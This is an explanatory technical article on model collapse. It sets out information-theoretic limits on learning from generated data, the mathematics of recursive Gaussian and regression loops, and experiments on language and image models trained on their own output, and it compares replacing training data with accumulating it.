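# The risks of AI systems learning about the world from other models' output instead of observation

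## What changes when a model learns from predictions instead of observations

For most of the history of machine learning, people and instruments supplied the data that systems learned from, such as photographs, sensor logs, books and human-written web pages. A growing share now comes from other models, as text, images, image labels and simulated environments in which a system practises. Researchers call this generated or synthetic data. It reflects the world only as far as the model that produced it does, so a second model that learns from it can inherit the first one's mistakes and gaps along with what it got right.

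Here, the opposite of generated data is an observation, which is data whose content was determined by the part of the world it describes. Measurements, eyewitness records and the results of running programs are all observations.

A weather model can estimate the temperature on the floor of a mountain valley using only stations on the surrounding slopes. On most nights, the estimate might be within a degree of what a thermometer on the valley floor reads. But on a clear, still night, cold air drains downhill and pools on the valley floor. The thermometer might drop to minus eight while the estimate stays near minus two, because the cold air never reached the stations on the slopes.

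If we train a second model on a year of readings, it can learn that clear, still nights in the valley are much colder than the slope temperatures suggest, even if nobody thought to look for this. A year of estimates doesn't contain that pattern. A second model trained on the estimates can learn only the first model's formula for turning slope temperatures into valley temperatures. Ten million estimates would let it learn the formula very precisely, but it still wouldn't learn about the cold nights. The two cases differ in grounding, which is the dependence of a model's predictions on observations of the thing it predicts. The estimates have some grounding in the slopes, but they are connected to the valley floor only through the formula.

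Observations can be wrong too. A thermometer in direct sun reads high, and a good model may well be more accurate than a bad instrument. But a faulty thermometer still responds to the actual temperature in the valley, so someone who compares its readings with those of other instruments can find the fault and correct for it.

### The terms

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, such as every possible overnight low temperature. A sample is one or more outcomes drawn according to those probabilities, and the tail of the distribution is its rare outcomes. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes a generative model as one that learns an approximation of the unknown distribution behind a dataset, so that users can draw new samples from the approximation.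 A language model does this for text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it.

Real data is data from the original source that a model is meant to learn. It overlaps with observation but is not the same thing. For example, a newspaper horoscope is real data for a model of newspaper prose, but it is not an observation of anything in the sky.

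When one model's output becomes another's training data, the first is called the teacher and the second the student. In *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo describes training large teacher models and then using them to train smaller student models that can run on the car in real time. A simulator is a program that computes what an environment would do next, given its current state and an action. Programmers can write its rules by hand, or a model can learn them from recordings, in which case it is called a learned simulator.

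### The data processing inequality

The path from the valley to the second model is a chain with four links:

world (X) → observed data (D) → model (M) → generated data (G)

The arrows carry a strong assumption, that each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it. Nothing else about the world gets in on the way. Information theory measures what one quantity reveals about another by their mutual information, I(A; B), the average number of bits by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. For the chain above, the data processing inequality is

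I(X; G) ≤ I(X; D)

or in words, the generated data can hold at most as much information about the world as the observed data held. The short proof that Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give for a trained model carries over to the model's output. One can split the information that D and G jointly hold about X in two ways:

I(X; D, G) = I(X; D) + I(X; G | D) = I(X; G) + I(X; D | G)

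The term I(X; G | D) is the information about X that the generated data G adds once the observations D are known. It is zero by the assumption about the chain. Rearranging gives I(X; G) = I(X; D) − I(X; D | G). Mutual information is never negative, so G cannot contain more information about X than D does. The term I(X; D | G) is the information about X that is in the observations but missing from the generated data.

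Suppose frost forms on half of all nights, and a cheap sensor records the wrong answer on one night in ten, in either direction. A perfect record would carry 1 bit of information about frost per night, but this one carries 0.53. If a model then reads the record and misreports it one time in ten, its answer carries 0.32 bits. If we ask the model about the same night many times, and its errors are independent between answers, the majority answer converges on the sensor's record. The information therefore rises toward 0.53 bits but never exceeds it.

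Randomness in a model's sampling adds no information about the world, because the random numbers have no connection with it. If G's output trains a new model, whose output trains another, the same inequality applies at every step, so each generation (one round of training and sampling) can only preserve or lose information about the world. Li and colleagues expect loss in practice, since samples are finite and training is imperfect, and they treat model collapse, the degradation of models over generations of training on generated data, as the predicted outcome. The inequality doesn't specify how fast information is lost, so it is compatible with a loss too small to matter.

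### What the inequality leaves open

The theorem limits what a student can learn from generated data to the information in the teacher's observations. A student that has seen none of those observations can still gain a great deal from the data. Mutual information also differs from accuracy. A sensor wired backwards, which records frost exactly when there is none, is always wrong but carries the full bit of information about whether there is frost.

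A deeper reservation is that mutual information counts everything an observer with unlimited computation could extract, while real learners have limited computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with encryption. An encrypted text and its plain version have the same mutual information with any label one might want to predict, but a person can make the prediction only after decrypting the text. Decryption adds no information in the sense defined by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, but it lets the reader use what was already there. Generated data can also make information easier to use, for instance when a teacher spells out the steps of a solution that its source gave in compressed form.

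*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes this further and suggests that classical measures of information miss something. Its main example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play using only the rules of a game and games against itself. By the classical measures, it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training algorithm are both short. The paper makes a similar point with Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules on a grid produce shapes that move and interact. An observer with unlimited computation could just run the rules, but a limited one gains by learning the shapes. The paper proposes a measure called epiplexity, which is the structural information that a computationally bounded observer can extract from data. It adds that high epiplexity does not guarantee usefulness on any particular task.

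None of this violates the inequality. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives what seems to be the right explanation, which is that more computation lets a limited learner extract more of the information already in its inputs, but no more than those inputs contain. How much this helps depends on how complete the inputs are. The rules of a board game determine everything about the game, so computation can in principle recover all of it. Computation would help much less in the valley example, because the slope temperatures determine very little about the cold nights.

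The chain also need not stay closed. A fluid-dynamics program with a map of the terrain could predict the pooling of cold air with no thermometer on the valley floor, because the laws of physics and the map bring in further information about the world. Li and colleagues write S for any such outside signal, and the bound becomes

I(X; G) ≤ I(X; D, S) = I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

where the last term is what the signal reveals about the world beyond the observations already in hand. A common source of S is a verifier, meaning whatever accepts or rejects generated data before training: a person, a program, a proof checker or another model. If a model writes twenty candidate programs, a computer runs them against tests, and only those that pass go into the training set, then the test results are observations, and they shape what the next model learns. Sampling supplies the variety and the tests do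 the selecting.

A larger bound permits improvement but doesn't guarantee it. The signal also has to stay outside the loop, and Li and colleagues describe a case from their ongoing work in which it did not. They trained a judge model to infer what a user wanted from a conversation and decide whether a response complied, then repeatedly retrained it on its own earlier judgments. Although the responses it judged stayed the same, its acceptance rate fell with every iteration until it rejected nearly everything. Its individual critiques still looked plausible each time. They give no figures, so this clear example of a verifier failing is more an anecdote than an experiment.

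### How model output reaches later models

Some model output enters training data by accident, when a developer collects web pages that contain it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a model trained to reason. DeepSeek trained the base model only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But it found that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and its own model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. This is the company's own account, and it gives no count. Pages containing model output have become more common, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they made up about 24 percent of crawlable pages in August 2026, including pages with text that a model only edited.

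Developers also deliberately generate training data, now in very large quantities. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that its pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model acquires most of its knowledge. Four of the team's six models share a pre-training corpus of 22 trillion tokens. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for another model, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. The content of rephrased text comes largely from the source document, so it can stay close to any observations the source contained, but the rephrasing model can also drop a detail or add one.

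In the remaining route, the student acts in an environment that a model generates. Waymo (2026) announced a learned driving simulator, the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose Genie 3. The simulator produces matching camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light), including for situations that Waymo's cars have never directly observed. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that the company has driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions in virtual worlds. Waymo argues that Genie 3 learned from an enormous and varied set of videos, so the simulated scenes draw on observations from outside the fleet. Those observations do make D larger than the fleet's own logs, but the lidar returns in a scene that no Waymo car has observed are still predictions.

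### Three harms that come apart

The valley estimates are six degrees too warm on still nights. A student trained on them reproduces that error and adds some of its own, and the errors can accumulate if its output trains another model. Xie and Hu list the usual sources of error: a finite sample represents its distribution imperfectly, a model may be unable to express the true pattern, and training may not find the best fit the model can express. Li and colleagues note that within one round, independent mistakes tend to cancel while a systematic bias accumulates. Over many closed rounds, even chance errors can persist, because the later models have no original data to average them against.

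Rare cases can vanish from the training data even though every remaining statement may be correct. An event with a probability of one in a thousand is missing from a random sample of a thousand about 37 percent of the time, and a model that learned its frequencies only from that sample would never produce the event in training data for other models. People often make this worse by setting a generator to favour its likelier outputs, which removes rare cases before training begins. Average accuracy barely falls because rare cases make up so little of the average, but they may be most of what matters for a driving system.

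When several statements share a source, people or later models can mistake their agreement for independent evidence. The frost sensor described earlier is wrong on one night in ten. A majority vote of three such sensors with independent faults is wrong on about 3 nights in a hundred. A majority vote of three answers from a model that read a single sensor's record is wrong on about 12, and adding more answers can't bring that below 10. Someone who sees only three matching statements can't tell the two cases apart, so they may place too much confidence in the statements together even if no individual statement has become less accurate. Visokay and colleagues ran into this problem while choosing software to detect machine-written text. The errors of one commercial detector, Pangram 4, followed those of its open version too closely for its verdicts to count as an independent reading, so the researchers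 used Pangram 4 only to check the error rates of the detectors they deployed.

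## How errors grow when models are trained repeatedly on their own output

The data processing inequality shows that a closed chain of models cannot gain information about the world, but it doesn't specify how fast information is lost. A loop simple enough to solve exactly shows how the loss happens and what determines its speed. In this loop, each generation discards all earlier data and trains only on the previous model's output, a setup called replacement. Developers rarely train models this way, and keeping some real data changes the outcome considerably, but the theory and early experiments began with replacement.

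### The Gaussian chain

Two numbers describe a Gaussian, or bell curve: the mean μ, where it is centred, and the variance σ², which measures its spread. (The standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance.) Suppose the overnight lows at a weather station follow a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². We take n readings, compute their mean and variance, and call the Gaussian with those two values the first model. Then we draw n values from the model, throw the readings away, fit a second model to the drawn values, and continue. Each refit computes

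μₜ₊₁ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

σ²ₜ₊₁ = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (xᵢ − μₜ₊₁)²

from n values xᵢ drawn from the Gaussian with mean μₜ and variance σₜ². Dividing by n − 1 makes the variance estimate unbiased. Averaged over all the samples we might have drawn, it equals the variance of the distribution they came from, so nothing in the procedure favours a narrower curve or a wider one.

The mean of n draws misses the true mean of their distribution by a random amount whose average square is σₜ²/n. The misses in different generations are uncorrelated, so their squares add up, and the average variance stays at σ₀² throughout. After t generations, counting the first fit to real readings, the expected squared drift is

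E[(μₜ − μ₀)²] = tσ₀²/n

With n = 100 and t = 100, this equals σ₀², so the drift is typically about as large as the spread of the original temperatures.

The variance changes by multiplication. Each refit multiplies it by a random factor that averages exactly 1 and, for n = 100, scatters by about 14 percent either way. A rise of 14 percent followed by a fall of 14 percent leaves 0.98 of the starting value, so a long product of such factors usually ends up below 1 even though each factor averages 1. The logarithm of a factor averages about −1/(n − 1), which gives a typical variance of

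σₜ² ≈ σ₀² e^(−t/(n − 1))

For n = 100 and t = 100 the typical variance is about 0.36 of the original.

The average variance stays at 1 while the typical value falls to 0.36 because a minority of runs end with a very large variance. After 100 generations, about a quarter of runs have a wider spread than they started with, and the top 8 percent contribute half of the average. After 1,000 generations, the typical variance is about 0.00004 of the original, and a few runs in a million contribute half of the average, so someone who ran the loop a dozen times would almost certainly see the spread shrink to almost nothing every time.

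As the spread shrinks, the mean moves in smaller steps, and in almost every run it eventually settles at a wrong value. A typical run ends with a model that produces the same slightly wrong temperature over and over. For large n, the mean settles within about 0.8 original standard deviations of the truth in half of all runs, and more than 3 away in about one in ten. The expected drift keeps growing as tσ₀²/n only because of the rare runs in which the spread grew.

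Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved a version of this for Gaussians in any number of dimensions. They measured the gap between the latest model and the original with the Wasserstein distance, which in one dimension has the square

(μₜ − μ₀)² + (σₜ − σ₀)²

The expected value of this goes to infinity, while the variance goes to zero with probability 1. It is tempting to read the second fact as the cause of the first, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, point out that it can't be. The variance term stays bounded, so the wandering mean must produce the divergence. (They mark the variance term as going to zero. In a typical run it actually approaches σ₀², which is still bounded, so their point stands.)

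Averages and typical runs differ in the same way when the mean is known and only the variance is estimated. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, show that the expected squared error of the variance is then [(1 + 2/n)ᵗ − 1]σ₀⁴, which grows without limit, while the probability that the variance has fallen below any given positive threshold goes to 1. For n = 100 and t = 100, the expected squared error is already about 6σ₀⁴. They argue that an expectation over infinitely many hypothetical training histories is a poor guide to language models, which will go through only a few rounds in one actual history. The typical case is therefore more useful for planning a real training run.

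The choice of error measure matters here too. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* measures lost information instead of squared distance and finds that the drifting mean and the shrinking variance contribute equally. One can check this for a single refit using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The errors in the mean and the variance each add about 1/(2n).

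These changes are slow when the sample size n is large. The typical variance halves after about 0.7n generations, which is 69 generations for n = 100 and nearly 700,000 for n = 1,000,000. Increasing the sample size each generation slows them further. Xu and colleagues show that when only the mean needs estimating, doubling the sample every generation keeps the expected squared error within twice that of the first fit, however long the loop runs. To keep the error bounded, the sample has to grow faster than in proportion to the number of generations, so it soon becomes very large. A sample that starts at 1,000 and doubles each generation passes a million after ten generations.

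A systematic bias does damage much faster than sampling noise. If a sampler favours likely outputs and so cuts the standard deviation by 10 percent per generation, only 12 percent of the variance remains after ten generations, and increasing n doesn't slow the loss. Real generators often have such a bias, so sampling noise of the kind in the Gaussian chain probably causes only a minor part of the damage in experiments with large datasets.

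### How a rare item disappears

A one-in-a-thousand item is missing from a sample of 1,000 about 37 percent of the time, and a model that learns only from that sample's frequencies will then never produce it. If each later model trains only on the previous model's output, the item cannot return. If the item appeared once in the sample, its probability remains 0.001, and the chance of losing it in the next generation is again about 37 percent. If it appeared twice, that chance falls to about 14 percent.

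The chance that the item has disappeared rises to 73 percent after five samples and 84 percent after ten. Its expected count stays at one because, in the 16 percent of runs where it survives ten samples, it appears about six times on average. If a collection starts with 1,000 equally likely items, only about 160 remain after ten samples. These are all genuine, but on average they are roughly six times too common.

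Shumailov and colleagues show that, with probability 1, this process eventually leaves the model producing only a single item. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, so a rare item that started with a probability of one in a thousand has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the only item left.

A language model can write sentences it never saw in training, so it might give some probability to an item that its training sample missed. But that probability depends on how the model generalises, and nothing inside the loop can check it against the world. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) conclude in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that, in a statistical model of language models, training only on synthetic data always ends in collapse.

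A rare category can also keep its numbers while its contents change. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained image generators on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their reference share. Between rounds, the researchers had randomly perturbed some of the generated data. This pushed other items across the classifier's loose boundary for "bag" and made the actual bags look less typical, so neither change was visible in the total. Each round also included fresh real images, which made the loop milder than one trained only on its own output.

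### Three sources of error

Xie and Hu list three sources of error. Shumailov and colleagues named the same three in an earlier paper and described how each behaves over generations.

Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples and goes to zero as the sample grows. It is the only kind of error involved when a rare item disappears from a frequency table. Shumailov and colleagues consider it the primary reason errors grow with repeated training.

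Functional expressivity error arises when no model of the chosen kind can match the data. For example, suppose a single Gaussian is fitted to two equal clusters of values centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best fit is centred at 0, where few of the values lie, and makes values near 0 about 28 times as likely as they really are. Even unlimited data wouldn't fix this. But if samples are unlimited and training is perfect, the error occurs only once, because the second model can match the first exactly.

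Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, for example from the objective or from biases in gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's numbers step by step. It would remain even with infinite data and a model that could represent any function.

The three kinds of error interact, so a more flexible model can follow the true distribution more closely, but it can also fit the accidents of a particular sample and pass them on as if they were patterns. Some errors also come from generating the data rather than learning it. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) examines diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many steps. It separates four sources of error and shows that one of them, truncation, is enough to move the models progressively away from the real data, even though each round includes some fresh real samples.

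### The early experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125M, Meta's language model with 125 million parameters. The model already had general language ability, and they fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset the same size as the original. They repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

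They measured the result by perplexity on real test text. OPT-125M started at 115, and fine-tuning on the real text brought it down to 34, which means the model was as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. When the later models trained for five epochs (passes through the data) with no original text, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse. They were still much better than the untuned model, so they had learned part of the task from generated text. Schaeffer and colleagues, reading the curves in an earlier version of the paper, describe perplexity rising over successive generations and then falling to a plateau between 12.5 and 50 percent above the first model's.

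In a second variant, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. This result is often cited as evidence for keeping real data, and it probably is, but the second variant also ran for ten epochs instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the real data.

Over successive generations, the models produced more sequences that the first model would have been very likely to produce, but also more that it would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled passage on Revival architecture, and by the ninth generation the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. A penalty on repeated phrases didn't fix the problem, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

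Two features of the design make it hard to say how much of this would happen elsewhere. The researchers generated text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and so removes variety before any retraining. This would tend to increase the errors. They also started every generation from real prompts in the original dataset, which makes the loop less closed than the theory assumes and would tend to reduce the errors. The model was also tiny by current standards, so the experiment is best read as showing that the effect exists.

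Fine-tuning experiments also leave it unclear whether the damage comes from the data or from repeatedly updating the same weights. *SIGMA* (2026) separates the two by restarting from the same base model in every generation while the generated data continues to evolve. The outputs still contracted steadily but mildly over 50 generations, so the data alone can cause some narrowing, at least in this setup.

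Image models gave more visible results. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) studied three kinds of loop. In the first, each model trained only on generated images. In the second, the training data also included a fixed set of real images, and in the third, it included new real images every generation. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), the researchers retrained the models from scratch each time, and only the loop with new real images avoided degradation. The survey *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) describes the damage in StyleGAN2, an image generator, as cross-hatched artifacts, while other groups found blurring in a diffusion model.

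Alemohammad and colleagues also varied whether the sampler traded diversity for quality. They found that without enough fresh real data, either quality or diversity fell progressively, with a noticeable decline within a few generations. With a large dataset, sampling noise alone would be expected to cause a much slower decline, which again suggests that the biases of models and samplers cause most of it.

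### Lost facts and copied images

Perplexity doesn't measure whether a model still answers questions correctly. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model. They fine-tuned it over successive generations on Wikipedia text, of which 25, 50 or 100 percent was model-generated. They tested each generation on 100 questions in each of five subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models.

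One study describes three stages of decline. At first the model answers well and follows the format, then its accuracy falls while its answers remain well-formed and confident, and finally its output breaks down. When generated text made up 25 percent of the training data, the second stage came late in the run. At 50 percent it came around the middle, and at 100 percent it came early and was followed by gibberish.

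One question was about Spanish motives in the Americas. In the 25 percent run, the fourth generation still gave the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.945. The sixth generation answered that the Spanish were escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.936. Someone who saw only the second answer, or only the model's confidence, would have had little reason to suspect an error.

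The study is small and has some problems. Generation 0 is the same unmodified model in every run, yet for this question the paper lists a correct answer from it in two runs and a wrong one in the third. The researchers did no run on real text alone, so some of the loss may be ordinary forgetting, in which fine-tuning on one kind of text erodes knowledge of another. Consistent with this, accuracy fell about fifteen times more slowly when they used text about world religions and tested on world religions. Losses were larger with more generated text, which suggests that the generated text contributed, but the experiment can't show how much.

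The data from Keisha and colleagues only partly support their further claim that conventional quality measures miss the second stage. In the run on fully generated text, perplexity on the model's own output stayed fairly stable between generations 5 and 10, but perplexity on held-out human text rose sharply, so a developer who had set aside some human text would have had a warning.

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, repeat the claim that models lose accuracy before they lose fluency, but when they fine-tuned models on contaminated text, they found that the contamination didn't reduce accuracy. This doesn't contradict Keisha and colleagues, because the text came from a single round of generation and the experiments were small. But it does mean there is still little evidence that models stay fluent while becoming less factually accurate.

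For diffusion models, there is better evidence of a different change, in how much of their output is new. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a series of these models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, replacing the training data each time and starting each model from scratch. They measured novelty as the average distance between each generated image and the nearest image in the training set.

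The distance fell almost exponentially from one generation to the next. Early models produced novel images, but after several generations the models could only copy their training images. The decline was slower with more training images. A series that began with 32,768 real photographs moved gradually from novelty to copying, while one that began with 1,024 copied from the start.

The number of training images stayed the same throughout each series, so a shortage of images can't explain the change. Shi and colleagues attribute it to falling entropy, a measure of how spread out the data is. The generated images formed many tight clusters, though together these covered about the same range as before. A model can memorise 32,768 near-duplicates more easily than 32,768 different photographs. Across all the dataset sizes and generations, entropy correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the novelty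 measure. The variance of the data was a much weaker predictor, because it depends on the overall range and is barely affected by the clustering.

Vanishing variance is the main symptom in the Gaussian chain, but Shi and colleagues note that variance takes an extremely large number of generations to become negligible, while the diversity and visual quality of images deteriorate quickly. A single Gaussian has no clusters, so it can't show this kind of damage.

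### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

By this point "collapse" has referred to a drifting mean, a vanishing spread, a missing item, a higher perplexity and a model that copies its training images. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions in use:

1. Average error on real data rises catastrophically, often without a statement of what counts as catastrophic.
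2. Average error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone.
3. Average error grows without limit over the generations.
4. The variance or diversity of the output shrinks towards zero.
5. The scaling law changes, so that adding data no longer improves the model in the way that adding real data would.
6. Some modes (the main clusters in the data) disappear or blur together.
7. The tail disappears.
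8. The model begins to produce things that the real distribution does not contain.

The Gaussian chain shows how much these definitions differ. After ten generations with n = 1,000, the expected squared drift is 1 percent of the original variance, and the typical variance has fallen by about 1 percent. Few people would call changes of this size catastrophic, but under the second definition the chain has already collapsed. Under the third and fourth, it is certain to collapse if the loop runs forever, although the third holds only for the average over runs.

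Definitions of collapse also shift within papers. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of the tail and late collapse as convergence to a distribution that barely resembles the original. In their language experiment, however, error levelled off and later models produced improbable text that the first model would not have written. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result counts as collapse under the eighth definition but not under the third, sixth or seventh. Their case for excluding the seventh is weaker, because the growing share of highly probable text could well have displaced some rare but genuine text.

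The clearest disagreement is over one graph from Alemohammad and colleagues. They trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of faces in a loop that kept the real images and added generated ones. They scored each generation of the model by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. The distance doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as collapse because quality was worse than with real data alone. In a 2024 paper that Schaeffer co-wrote, Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

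Both readings of the curve are accurate, because the first group used the second definition and the other used the third. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues describe the same difficulty with language models in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, where studies differ in both what they test and what they measure. For a developer deciding whether to train on such data, the height of the plateau matters more than whether the result is called collapse. A generator whose distance from real images has doubled may be unusable even if it never gets worse.

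## When real data kept in training limits the damage

In most of the loops described so far, new data replaced the earlier data at every generation. Developers tend to add data instead. Meta trained the first three generations of its Llama language models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, and a later crawl of the web picks up old pages along with new ones. Under accumulation, each model trains on the original real data plus everything that earlier models in the series produced. In the simplest case that theorists can solve, the error stops growing, even though the real data's share of the pool shrinks toward zero if nobody adds more.

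### Why old data holds an estimate in place

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two regimes in linear regression. A linear model predicts a number y from d inputs by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. The true weights are w*, and each observed y also contains random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T real examples. It then labels T new examples, with noise of the same variance added, and the next model learns from those labels.

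The formulas are easiest to derive if every batch has the same inputs and only the labels change. Write eₙ for the error that the noise in batch n causes in a fit to that batch alone. Under replacement, the nth model's weights are

ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ

so each generation inherits the previous estimate and adds a full-sized error of its own. The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up:

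E[‖ŵₙ − w*‖²] = n · σ²d/(T − d − 1)

The fraction is the expected squared error of a single fit to real data, when the inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables. The error therefore grows linearly with the number of generations.

Under accumulation, a fit to the whole pool is the average of the fits to its n batches. The first n − 1 of these already average to ŵₙ₋₁, and the newest is centred on ŵₙ₋₁ because the previous model wrote its labels. This gives

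ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

E[‖ŵₙ − w*‖²] = σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The new batch makes up 1/n of the pool, so its noise can move the estimate only 1/n as much as before.

With 10 inputs, 111 examples per batch and noise of variance 1, the first fit has an expected squared error of 0.1. After 100 generations, replacing the old data each time raises the error to 10, while accumulating data raises it to only 0.163. Part of the difference comes from the larger pool of data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a halfway case, in which the nth model trains on n batches' worth of data, all freshly generated by the previous model. The error is then 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is 0.52 after 100 generations. It keeps growing, though only logarithmically, whereas keeping the old data puts a ceiling on the error.

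That ceiling is still above the error of the first model, which was fit only to real data. Accumulating data limits the loss of what that model learned, but the synthetic batches add no new information. Someone who knew which batch was real could cut the squared error by up to 39 percent by discarding the rest.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the result, with the same constant, from regression to exponential families, a broad class of standard distributions that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson. These results describe averages, which can mislead, as the Gaussian chain showed. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves stronger results for regression and Gaussian fitting, which hold with probability 1, and finds that collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or the loop retains it.

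### Accumulation in neural networks

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same comparison on language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. The original data was TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the "real" data was also generated, but it was still what the models were meant to learn. In each generation, the researchers sampled a new dataset as large as the original, either replaced the old data with it or added it to the old data, and trained a new model from scratch.

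Loss on held-out stories rose under replacement for every model size and sampling setting tested. Under accumulation it stayed level or fell. The accumulating models also trained for more steps, because each made one pass through a larger pool, which may explain why their loss sometimes fell. The extra training doesn't explain the whole difference, since models trained on equally large but fully generated datasets still got worse, though more slowly than under replacement, as expected in the halfway case.

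Results for other kinds of data were more mixed. In a diffusion model of molecular shapes, loss stayed roughly constant over eight generations of accumulation. Variational autoencoders, an older type of image generator, were trained on photographs of faces. Their error kept rising under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in their main features, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define avoiding collapse as keeping the error bounded, and by that standard a model can avoid collapse while losing some of the rarer cases in the data. In an earlier experiment by Martínez and colleagues, which used a different architecture and a much smaller dataset, quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention this result but don't explain the discrepancy.

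### Real and generated samples that nobody can tell apart

In all of these loops, the only real data is the initial batch. A web crawl also brings in new human writing, mixed with new model output that nobody can reliably separate from it. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses this situation for a Gaussian in any number of dimensions. The pool starts with real samples. Each round adds a batch drawn partly from the true distribution and partly from the latest fitted model, then refits the mean and covariance to the whole pool, treating every sample alike.

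Let sₜ be the real share of the batch added in round t, and wₜ the fraction of the enlarged pool that this batch makes up. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when

Σ sₜwₜ = ∞

Suppose the fitted mean is currently too high. The older samples in the pool average to this wrong value, and so, in expectation, do the new generated ones. Only the new real samples move the mean toward the true value. Their weight in the pool is sₜwₜ, so on average each round multiplies the existing error by 1 − sₜwₜ. Over many rounds, the product of these factors goes to zero only if the terms sₜwₜ add up to infinity. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the mean, the covariance and the fitted distribution as a whole all converge under this condition, and that none of them converges without it.

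If every batch has the same size, wₜ is roughly 1/t. Any constant share of real data is then enough, because the sum of 1/t diverges. The share can even shrink to zero, as long as it does so slowly enough. A share of 1/ln t is enough, because the sum of 1/(t ln t) grows like ln ln t and so diverges. With a share of 1/(ln t)², the sum is finite and the estimates never reach the truth. This last result follows from the same criterion, though the paper's own examples of failure, 1/t and 1/√t, shrink much faster.

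These two logarithmic schedules differ less in practice than the theorem might suggest, because a process can satisfy the criterion and still correct errors far too slowly to be useful. With a real-data share of 1/ln t, which is 14 percent at round 1,000, about a sixth of the error a run had at round 10 still remains at round one million, before counting new sampling noise. With a share of 1/(ln t)², which is 2 percent at round 1,000, about two thirds of that error remains forever.

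The rates are therefore more informative than the criterion. For batches of constant size with a constant generated share g, and N samples in the pool, the expected squared error of the mean falls in proportion to

- 1/N if g is below one half
- (ln N)/N if g is exactly one half
- 1/N^(2(1 − g)) if g is above one half

The threshold arises because two errors shrink at different rates. The square of the sampling error falls as 1/N, as it would with purely real data. The error left over from early rounds is multiplied by about 1 − (1 − g)/t in round t, so its square falls as 1/N^(2(1 − g)). The slower one eventually dominates, and the threshold is at g = 1/2, where the two rates are equal.

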